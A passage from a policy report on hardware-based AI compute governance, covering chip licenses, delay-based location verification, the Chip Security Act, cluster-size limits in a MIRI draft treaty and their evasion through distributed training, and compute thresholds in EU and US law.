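Licenses and quotas belong in the second class of policy logic, limits with memory. A quota clearly does, since the chip has to record how much has been used. A license with only an expiry date does too, although it could be classed as a fixed limit because the processor just compares the time with a number. The clock has to keep running through a power cut, and the owner has the same motive to reset it as to reset a usage counter.

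The obligation does not require general computation. Verifying a signature takes far more code than comparing two numbers, but the code is the same for every license. The manufacturer would have to replace that code if someone broke the signature scheme, which is why Petrie and Aarne would ideally use a scheme that can resist quantum computers. Replacing the code would not change the rule. If a regulator decided to shorten licenses from four years to one, it would write an earlier date in the next license, without updating the policy. Only a license with a further condition, such as being valid only at an approved site, would need a table rule.

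### The power to withhold renewal

Because a license lapses by default, its issuer can switch off a chip by not renewing the license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as the main benefit, a "pause button" for AI development that works even after the hardware is in use. For the chip's owner, it is a serious risk. Aarne and Petrie class operating licenses as "discretionary enforcement" because an issuer can single out one user for any reason, whereas a set of rules binds everyone alike. The chips would also stop if the issuer lost its funding or its signing key, even if it had not intended to stop them.

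An ordinary remote off switch would leave chips running if the issuer failed, but a thief could defeat it by unplugging the network cable. A license can work on a chip that the issuer can't reach only if the chip is off by default.

Designers can choose how many parties must agree to license a chip. Suppose n bodies hold signing keys and a chip accepts any license with k valid signatures. A forger then has to steal k keys, and the chip stops only if at least n − k + 1 bodies refuse to sign. With three bodies and k = 1, one stolen key is enough to forge licenses, but a chip shuts down only if all three bodies refuse to sign. With k = 3, a forger needs all three keys, but any one body can shut down every chip. Petrie suggests a threshold such as two-thirds to guard against stolen keys. Aarne and Petrie, who are more concerned here with abuse, suggest that a signature from any one of several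 major states could suffice. The two protections conflict, and if one signature is enough, a single lenient state could keep a chip running when all the others wanted to stop it.

Aarne and Petrie also propose guaranteeing some minimum use of a chip without a license. It might still run any workload in a small cluster with a slow network, or keep running workloads that the authorities had irrevocably approved. This would protect a hospital or university from a complete shutdown, but the chip would have to measure its cluster or recognize the workload, both harder than checking a date. Longer licenses are a cruder protection. If a license has a year left, the owner has time to appeal or find other hardware, but a regulator facing an emergency has to wait a year for it to expire.

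These measures reduce the issuer's power without removing it, and whether that is acceptable depends on the alternative. A company that could not otherwise buy the chips may well accept a license from a foreign regulator, as Petrie envisions. A major state is unlikely to let a rival have sole control over the licenses its data centers need. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual version in which each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power, giving both a reason to negotiate. Each bloc would still have to trust the hardware, because the designer of the guarantee processor might have hidden a flaw in the licensing mechanism that let it restrict the other side's chips.

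## Limits on where a chip may run

A US export license names a destination, and a buyer who wants to move controlled chips to another country generally needs further permission. After delivery, officials depend largely on company records, tips and occasional visits to know where the chips are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

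Under this rule, a chip may run only in approved places. But a chip has no built-in way to determine its location, and its owner controls the building, the power supply and the network around it.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

Most proposals for locating a chip use signal delay, because an owner can slow a signal down but cannot make it travel faster than light. This method is much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake. Satellite signals are weak and rarely reach the inside of a data center, and an owner could feed the receiver false ones. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rates delay as the most promising approach.

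The check relies on a landmark, a trusted server at a known location. The landmark starts a timer and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signed number, and the landmark stops the timer and verifies the signature. The owner cannot prepare the reply in advance because the number is random, and a different chip closer to the landmark cannot reply instead because it lacks the key.

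If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, the distance d between the landmark and the chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 ms proves that the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the signal's sender. The total is divided by two because the signal travels there and back. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator who suspects that the owner has a radio link would use 1,500 km instead.

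The chip is usually much closer than the formula suggests, because cables take detours, routers hold data briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 of the 10 ms, the signal traveled for only 6 ms, so the chip is within 600 km. But we can subtract those 4 ms only if we are certain the chip could not have signed faster.

These delays, and any that the owner adds on purpose, make the chip look farther away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be, because the signal can travel only so far in that time. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, since the chip could be in another country or next door on a congested line.

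To keep a chip out of China, a regulator has to require that it be close enough to an approved landmark that no point within the permitted distance is in China. A landmark in China could not test the rule "the chip must not be in China", because an owner there could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms is enough to show that the chip is outside China, even if the signal travels at the speed of radio. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive replies within about 1.3 ms, and many data centers that really are in Vietnam could not reply that fast.

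### Why delay cannot settle a border

A narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor. Suppose one data center is in Singapore, right beside a landmark, and another is 30 km away in Johor. Over a straight fiber, a reply from Johor would take only 0.3 ms longer than one from Singapore. Differences in routing and signing time could easily exceed that. If the Singapore chip takes 1 ms to reply, the formula places it within 100 km of the landmark, which includes both sites. To exclude Johor, the landmark would have to reject every reply slower than 0.3 ms, which would also exclude many chips that are in Singapore.

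Additional landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every landmark's circle, but they don't narrow it to a few kilometers. An unsigned briefing, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites 2022 work by Katharina Kohls and colleagues in which the median error was under 100 km, and notes that accuracy depends on how densely the landmarks are spaced. Even a median error of 50 km would be too large to tell the two data centers apart. An estimated position is also weaker evidence than a maximum distance, because an owner can shift the estimate by delaying replies to only some landmarks, whereas these delays only enlarge the circles.

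If a treaty confined chips to declared buildings, signal delay would be too coarse to verify their location unless inspectors installed a landmark in each building. Even then, a signal takes only 0.01 ms to travel a kilometer of fiber and back, so the result would depend almost entirely on how precisely the chip's processing time was known. Inspectors would probably find it easier to count the chips and seal the racks.

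Delay checks also work only if the private key is still inside the chip. An owner who extracted the key could install it in an ordinary computer near the landmark and run the chip anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. A regulator would need to distinguish among millions of chips, and some owners would try to make one chip pass for another.

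### Reporting a location and locking a region

A government could use the same measurement to report violations or to block them. For reporting, the chip needs almost no policy, because it only has to reply to the landmark:

```
on challenge(random_number):
    reply(sign(random_number))
```

The regulator's computer looks up the maximum delay for that landmark and flags any chip that exceeds it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, chipmakers could add the reply function through a firmware update, and regulators would use the results to choose which cases to investigate.

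Under region locking, the chip itself stops working outside the approved area. In one design, the landmark measures the round-trip delay to the chip and sends the chip a signed certificate with the result. The landmark measures the delay because the chip's owner can't slow the landmark's clock. If the chip measured it, an owner who slowed the chip's clock to half speed could make a 20 ms round trip look like 10 ms.

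```
on new_certificate(C):
    if C.landmark in LANDMARKS
       and signature_valid(C, KEY[C.landmark])
       and C.device == this_device
       and C.delay <= MAX_DELAY[C.landmark]:
        last_confirmed = max(last_confirmed, C.time)

every hour:
    if clock - last_confirmed > GRACE_PERIOD:
        stop()
```

The policy lists landmarks, each with a public key and a maximum delay, and sets one time limit. Where delay is too imprecise to establish location, the regulator could add a list of approved sites and accept a certificate from an inspector who has seen the chip at one of them. Region locking is therefore a table rule, but it also needs a clock and a record of the last successful check. That record is easier to protect than a usage quota because an owner who restores an old copy only makes the last successful check look older.

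The grace period is the hardest number to choose. A 30-day period would let a smuggler use a chip for up to 30 days after moving it. With a one-hour period, a damaged undersea cable could shut down every data center that depends on a landmark at the other end, because rerouting the traffic would add many milliseconds to each reply. The regulator could reduce that risk by placing several landmarks in each region. Alternatively, it could leave the lock out of the chip and decline to renew the operating license of any chip that misses its checks.

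### Changing the list of countries

Governments change their lists of restricted countries far more often than data centers are replaced. Updating a region lock to match normally requires only editing its table of landmarks. The regulator adds landmarks in a newly approved country and deletes those in a country that loses approval. If a newly restricted country is near an approved one, the regulator also lowers the maximum delay for landmarks close to the border. Different lists for different chips would require one more column in the table, for the chip's model or its TPP, both of which the manufacturer can record permanently.

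General computation would not help with the difficult cases. If the United States restricted Malaysia but not Singapore, no program could distinguish two data centers 30 km apart, one in each country, because their replies contain too little information. The regulator would need better evidence, such as an inspector's certificate.

A single chip cannot enforce the rule that Chinese companies must keep most of their H200s outside mainland China, because whether a chip may run in Shenzhen depends on where all its owner's other chips are. The guarantee processors could exchange records to keep a shared count. It would be much simpler for officials to assign each chip to a region when they grant the export license and write that region into the chip's table. The buyer would lose some freedom to move chips, but each chip could then apply the rule on its own.

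### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Under the main provisions, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on covered chips that go to or move within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

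The mechanism need not be part of the chip. The bill accepts periodic on-site audits, attestations from companies and ping-based checks (the delay measurements described above). In an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an attestation would require a company with headquarters in the United States to certify that all the chips were accounted for and to satisfy the Commerce Department that it kept secure and continuous control of them. That draft also let the department approve other mechanisms.

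Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company with something to hide could rearrange its equipment before the auditors arrived. The deadlines are also longer. The March text gives the department twice the original bill's 180 days to impose the first requirement. The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the Act became law this month with those deadlines, the first requirement could come as late as December 2027 and the stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030.

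A separate rule, also due within a year, would require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This wording suits delay checks well, because a slow or missing reply counts as a failure to confirm that a chip is outside China, even though it never proves that the chip is there. The rule would also require reports of evidence of tampering, and it would allow reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before a report is due.

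These provisions require only reporting, and none of them requires a chip to stop working. An earlier version of the Act included a clause saying it would not require any "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, wants to go further and plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

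Congressional leaders intend to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed, agreeing to include the act and two other chip bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Two days later, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). The final text could still differ from the committee's version.

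### What CSET found

The most thorough comparison of location methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise described its findings to Tavenner. The paper covers physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, ping checks, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. It assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

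CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. This is stricter than the bill, which would also accept a company's attestation.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that passed. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping checks. Feldgoise still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on a suspicious result. Ping checks don't work without a network connection, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests on-site audits for data centers kept offline.

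The simulations show which method is the better value, but not how much smuggling either would prevent. Feldgoise says that ping checks have serious limitations, and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter by raising smugglers' costs. A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

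### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that when he discussed the technical requirements with Nvidia's representatives, they told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked about this, Newsroom America reports. The evidence for what Nvidia said is therefore the recollection of one lawmaker, who is a sponsor of the bill.

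There is better evidence that the basic technique works. Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. IAPS estimated that a software-only version could cost less than $1 million. In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

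Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of its products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That decision is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

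The industry's other objections are more substantial. The association also called the security features costly and said that rushing to require them could undermine trust in American chips abroad. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit location features to compromise the systems that use the chips. Supporters reply that the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and would not have access to models or data, but a bug could give an attacker more access than the designers intended. The risk would be greater with region locking, because an attacker who took control of the landmarks or their keys could shut down the chips as well as locate them.

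Smugglers are a harder test of feasibility than neoclouds. Under a reporting scheme, a chip keeps working after a smuggler disconnects it from the internet. BIS would learn that the chip had stopped responding, and perhaps which company had bought it, but not where it had gone. A region lock would make the chip useless once the grace period ended, unless the smuggler could replace the firmware or break into the chip.

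## Limits on cluster size

Location rules control where chips are but not how many an owner connects. Someone with a hundred thousand chips in an approved country could still train the largest models there. The MIRI draft therefore limits how many AI chips anyone may keep together outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues call a set of chips above this limit a covered chip cluster.

The limit is the capacity of 16 H100s, or 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP. Chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster, and so is a single GB200 NVL72, a server with 72 of Nvidia's newer chips.

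The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a version of the treaty with notes explaining why the limit is 16 H100s. Using 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the draft's threshold for monitoring training runs, and two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, its threshold for banning them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would leave evaders with less computing power, but inspectors would have to find smaller clusters, which are easier to hide. According to the notes, the limit might nevertheless have to drop to 8.

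### Translating the definition into logic

As a policy, the definition looks short:

```
group = all chips that are
            in the same place as this_chip,
            or on links totaling more than MAX_LINK,
            or working together with this_chip
if sum(TPP of group) > MAX_TPP
   and site not in DECLARED_SITES:
    stop()
```

Adding up the TPP is an ordinary shared count. It is much harder to establish which chips belong in the group.

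Bandwidth is the easiest of the three conditions to measure, because a guarantee processor on a chip's network connection can count the data that passes through. The draft's figure is a total over all the links between servers, so the processors would have to combine their readings. A regulator could avoid this by giving each server its own cap. If five servers may each send at most 5 Gbit/s, their total can't exceed 25 Gbit/s.

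Co-location depends on where the chips are, so the three H100 servers count as one cluster even if no cable connects them. Chips that aren't connected can't detect each other. Measuring signal delay doesn't solve this, because an owner can slow the replies to make neighboring chips look far apart. The chip would need a certificate from an inspector who has counted the chips at the site.

The condition about working together requires judging how the servers are used. Two servers that exchange 50 Mbit/s might be training a model together, or one might be backing up its files to the other. If operators labeled their jobs honestly, the chips could add up the capacity behind each label, as they would count FLOP across a cluster. But an evader would give each server a different label. A more elaborate program could look for suspicious traffic patterns, but the evader can encrypt the traffic and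 vary its timing.

A regulator could replace this condition with a stricter one that ignores purpose and lets a chip exchange data only with chips on an approved list. The stricter condition would block some harmless connections, but a chip can check whether it is met.

The draft also forbids owners from rotating small sets of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. To enforce this, a chip would have to record when it last changed groups, and it might block another change for 30 days.

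### Encrypted cluster formation

For a chip to refuse connections, it needs to know which device is at the other end. Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure in which the guarantee processors set up an encrypted cluster before work begins:

1. The operator declares a network graph, which lists every device by a unique ID and shows which devices may send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it has to send data to.
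3. It obtains those devices' public keys. In one version it asks an outside body, which approves the list and can also set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other it looks the keys up in a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
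6. The recipients decrypt the session key with their private keys, check the sender's approval if the policy requires it, and load the session key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

A chip that is not on the list cannot read the data it receives. The chips use the public keys only during setup, then switch to session keys, which handle the traffic much faster. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. But this means an attacker who breaks into one recipient can read everything the sender transmits to the group and forge messages from the sender.

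The size limit fits into the third step. If an outside body approves the graph, that body can add up the capacity, and the chip only has to check a signature. If the chips use a stored table, the table could list each device's TPP beside its public key, and the guarantee processors would add up the values.

The graph matters because a chip or network switch normally has information only about the devices directly connected to it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Such a cap doesn't necessarily limit the size of the cluster. If each chip may communicate with 15 others, those chips can connect to others in turn, and the chain can extend to thousands of chips without any chip exceeding the cap. Given the whole graph, a guarantee processor can follow the connections and count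 all the chips in the chain. This takes more code than a comparison, but the code is the same for every graph.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's NVLink connections, Nvidia's fast links between chips, would take about 3% as many operations as the chip itself can perform:

900 × 10⁹ bytes/s × 75 operations/byte ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations/s) ≈ 3%

This assumes that the links are always full. The encryption algorithm, AES-256, applies 14 rounds of about four operations to the data, which Petrie and Aarne round to 50 operations per byte. They add 50% for detecting altered messages. The estimate then divides by the H100's peak speed for 8-bit operations. It is accurate only to an order of magnitude, partly because that peak speed comes from circuits that multiply matrices and can't perform this kind of encryption. A manufacturer would more likely add a dedicated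 encryption circuit, which the H100 already has for its slower PCIe connection to the host computer.

### Fixed sets

Encryption can't isolate a group of chips completely, because the chips must send results outside the group to be useful. An evader could hide training data in those results and pass it to another cluster through an ordinary computer. The RAND report by Kulp and colleagues proposed a fixed set, in which a chip exchanges data at full speed only with a listed group of chips and slowly with everything else.

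```
on send(data, recipient):
    if recipient not in MY_SET:
        limit_speed(OUTSIDE_LIMIT)
```

Whoever writes the list decides how large the group is, so the chip doesn't have to count anything. It also doesn't have to detect the purpose of outside traffic, because the slow connection is supposed to make joint training impractical whatever the owner intends.

A list that nobody can change would cause problems when hardware fails. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, MIRI researcher Robi Rahman (2026) cites a Meta training run that had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a set of 16 chips would have a failure roughly every 130 days. Not every failure requires a new chip, but owners would need a secure way to replace a chip on the list without adding a seventeenth.

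No manufacturer has built an enforced fixed set of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip-level limits on networking as speculative, though it expects that limits in the surrounding infrastructure could be feasible in the near term. An attacker also wouldn't need to break every chip, because a few compromised devices could connect sets that are supposed to be separate.

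### The amendment of April 2026

In ordinary large-scale training, many servers hold copies of the same model and work on different data. After each step, which takes seconds, they average their gradients (the proposed changes to the model's weights). This requires very fast links. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the networks inside AI data centers but faster than almost any internet connection outside them.

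DiLoCo, a training method published in 2023, weakens that assumption. Each server runs many training steps on its own before averaging its changes with the others. Averaging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic about a hundredfold, and compression cuts it further. An evader could therefore spread a training run over many small groups of chips (nodes), each below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and connect them over the internet.

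The draft already prohibited this, since the nodes would be working together. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that an owner whose node was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger, because each node would look legal on its own.

Rahman built a simulator to find out how much an evader could achieve this way. It starts with the number of operations the chips perform and reduces it by an efficiency factor, η:

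equivalent compute = operations performed × η

The result is the compute that a single well-connected cluster would have needed. The simulator calculates η by multiplying the losses from averaging rarely, compressing the gradients, combining copies that have drifted apart and, where the model is split between nodes, compressing the intermediate results. Rahman fitted these losses to published experiments. A further adjustment penalizes models that are too small for the amount of training data.

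In one scenario, an evader has 34 nodes, each with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips and a 100 Mbit/s connection. Over about two years, they reach the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's threshold for banned training, with an efficiency of 37%. The hardware costs $31 million, about three times as much as for a single cluster. Even if all 34 nodes transmit at full speed, their traffic totals only 3.4 Gbit/s, far below the draft's threshold of 25 Gbit/s.

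These figures rely heavily on extrapolation. The experiments behind the main efficiency factors used models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies. Rahman also assumes that the evader has enough good training data and can stay hidden for two years. The general finding is more reliable than the exact costs, since the simulated networks still exceed the thresholds by wide margins in six months.

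Memory turned out to matter because each node normally has to hold a full copy of the model. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less computing capacity than 16 H100s but more than three times the memory (4,000 GB versus 1,280 GB), so they can train a larger model while staying under the limit. Scher and colleagues had left memory out of the definition because they considered it less important than speed.

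MIRI's amendment of April 9, 2026, extends the definition to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, whatever its speed. According to the announcement, this nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many nodes. Rahman's full report, published the following month, gives the same figure for nodes but a cost increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest model that fits on an unregistered node shrinks from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion.

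The amendment does not affect a node of 16 H100s, which has exactly 1,280 GB of memory. In the simulator, two of these nodes, at $1.6 million, are the cheapest way to exceed the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. With 1 Gbit/s connections, these nodes are also the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The memory limit therefore seems most useful against evaders who want larger models or have slow connections.

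### Ten H200s and one new quantity

Suppose an owner has ten H200s in an undeclared building. Each has 141 GB of memory and, according to the January export rule in the Federal Register, a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000.

| Test | Ten H200s | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Under 210,000 TPP | 253,440 TPP | Passes |
| Accelerator memory | 1,410 GB | 1,280 GB | Fails |

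The owner didn't have to register these chips under the original definition, but under the amended one must either register them or remove one, since nine H200s have 1,269 GB. Rahman expects the memory limit to apply mostly to clusters of 17 or more chips, but fewer chips are enough to exceed it if they are newer.

Lowering the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 would require much less of the policy, because a regulator would only replace 253,440 with 126,720 and keep the same logic. The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the cluster size immediately for 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 could have used similar logic with much higher numbers. According to Rahman, that order and the rule proposed under it covered clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with links faster than 300 Gbit/s.

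Changing those numbers could not have covered the ten H200s without also covering slower clusters that the amendment leaves alone. The policy language therefore needs a term for memory. A chip designed for the original definition might report only its TPP and its traffic. If it could also report its memory, or if the table of public keys listed each chip's memory, the amendment would add one sum and one comparison to the policy.

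Logic that could add up any recorded property of a chip would make such amendments easier, but designers would have to be precise about what they record. The amended text refers to "accelerator memory", while the announcement refers to high-bandwidth memory, which most gaming cards don't have. A chip that reported only a number of gigabytes could not apply a limit that counts only high-bandwidth memory.

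### A class for each clause

Most of the definition fits in fixed logic, although much of it relies on information from other chips or from people.

| Clause | What the policy needs | Class |
|---|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents | The group's members and their TPP | Shared count |
| More than 1,280 GB of memory | The group's members and their memory | Shared count |
| Links above 25 Gbit/s in total | Traffic readings from every server | Shared count |
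| Chips in the same place | An inspector's certificate | Table rule |
| Networked to work together | The purpose of the traffic | None that is reliable |
| No rotation among sites | The date of the last change of group | Limit with memory |

If an outside body approves each network graph, that body adds up the capacity and memory, so the shared counts become table rules. A separate cap for each server turns the bandwidth clause into a fixed limit. A fixed set, which combines a table rule with a fixed limit on outside traffic, is the best available substitute for the clause about working together. General computation might help detect suspicious traffic, but it would not let a chip apply that clause reliably.

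### Whether a bandwidth limit still separates clusters

Developers have now trained sizable models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that performs competitively with similar models trained on centralized clusters. Rahman estimates that its training used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the threshold for the draft's ban. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so the slow connections caused little delay.

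The company Pluralis Research went further in using ordinary hardware. Its paper *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text) in 40 days. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, above the level at which the draft would begin monitoring. Each participant held only one part of the model, so a memory limit on each node would not by itself limit the model's size. Rahman's simulator treats this kind of splitting as possible but inefficient, and the memory amendment depends on it remaining inefficient.

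*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares the bandwidth that different methods need to train a model with 5 billion weights. Ordinary training needed 37 Gbit/s in one setting and 183 Gbit/s in another to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. The new method needed 0.59 and 3.0 Gbit/s, or about a quarter of that with stronger compression. A threshold of 25 Gbit/s falls between the two methods' requirements, so it would identify only developers still using ordinary training.

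Rahman's simulations suggest how far the threshold would have to fall. For each connection speed, they give the cheapest hardware that reaches the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP using small nodes:

| Connection per node | Nodes | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Evasion becomes prohibitively expensive for most evaders only when the bandwidth threshold is near 10 Mbit/s, 2,500 times lower than the draft's figure. The average American home connection is faster than that for both upload and download. If the definition used 10 Mbit/s, two gaming computers in different cities could count as linked, although they would still be far below the capacity limit. Bandwidth is therefore no longer a useful test of which chips belong to the same cluster.

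A 10 Mbit/s limit may still work if the chip enforces it, because a chip can restrict its own traffic even when its owner has a much faster connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training of a model with 8 billion weights sent an average of 2 to 3 GB/s (16 to 24 Gbit/s) between the servers, which is still below the draft's threshold. Answering users' text queries took only about 10 kB/s.

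The next test used DiLoCo, with the servers averaging their changes every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but it arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which an alarm set at 1 MB/s (8 Mbit/s) easily detected. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would stretch the 100 GB transfer to about 28 hours. However, the test used a basic version of DiLoCo. *Covenant-72B* compressed its gradients 146-fold, and if that worked equally well here, the transfer would take about 11 minutes at that limit.

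The limit can't fall much further without obstructing legitimate use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that a 72-chip server answering text queries at full capacity might need about 1.4 MB/s. Their image-generation test peaked at 0.7 MB/s even at one query every two seconds. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit and would need an exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model and scoring its answers, may need too little communication for such a limit to stop it.

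If training over slow links keeps improving, regulators could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, though *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that this would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total compute, because many small clusters can each stay within a size limit but together exceed a cap on training.

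## Caps on training compute

The limits on cluster size in the MIRI draft mainly protect another limit, on how much computation may go into training a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They chose training compute as a substitute because it is relatively easy to define and measure. Their draft has three thresholds:

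| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | More than 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Post-training | More than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns general patterns from a huge dataset. Post-training is any later training, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions. The draft also treats all further training of models that existed before the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could prevent people from modifying them heavily.

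Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found other proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some proposals have tiers. Under Tolga Bilge's proposal, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Changing one parameter could switch a chip between most of these proposals, although Bilge's middle tier would also need a certificate that the chip belongs to the laboratory.

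### Thresholds in current law

Laws in the European Union, California and New York already set compute thresholds that determine which developers have extra duties, but none of these laws requires a training run to stop at the threshold.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers could discourage a developer from starting a training run, but they don't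 stop one already in progress.

The Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which leaves open what to include. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting operations that directly update the final model and operations that produce training inputs specific to the model's current state. Its proposals do not bind the Commission.

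California's threshold is 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers the same models. Both laws rely mainly on transparency. For example, New York requires large developers to publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

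An earlier version of New York's law also required a model's training compute to have cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. A chip can count operations but cannot measure what its owner paid for them, so it would have needed a certificate to check that condition.

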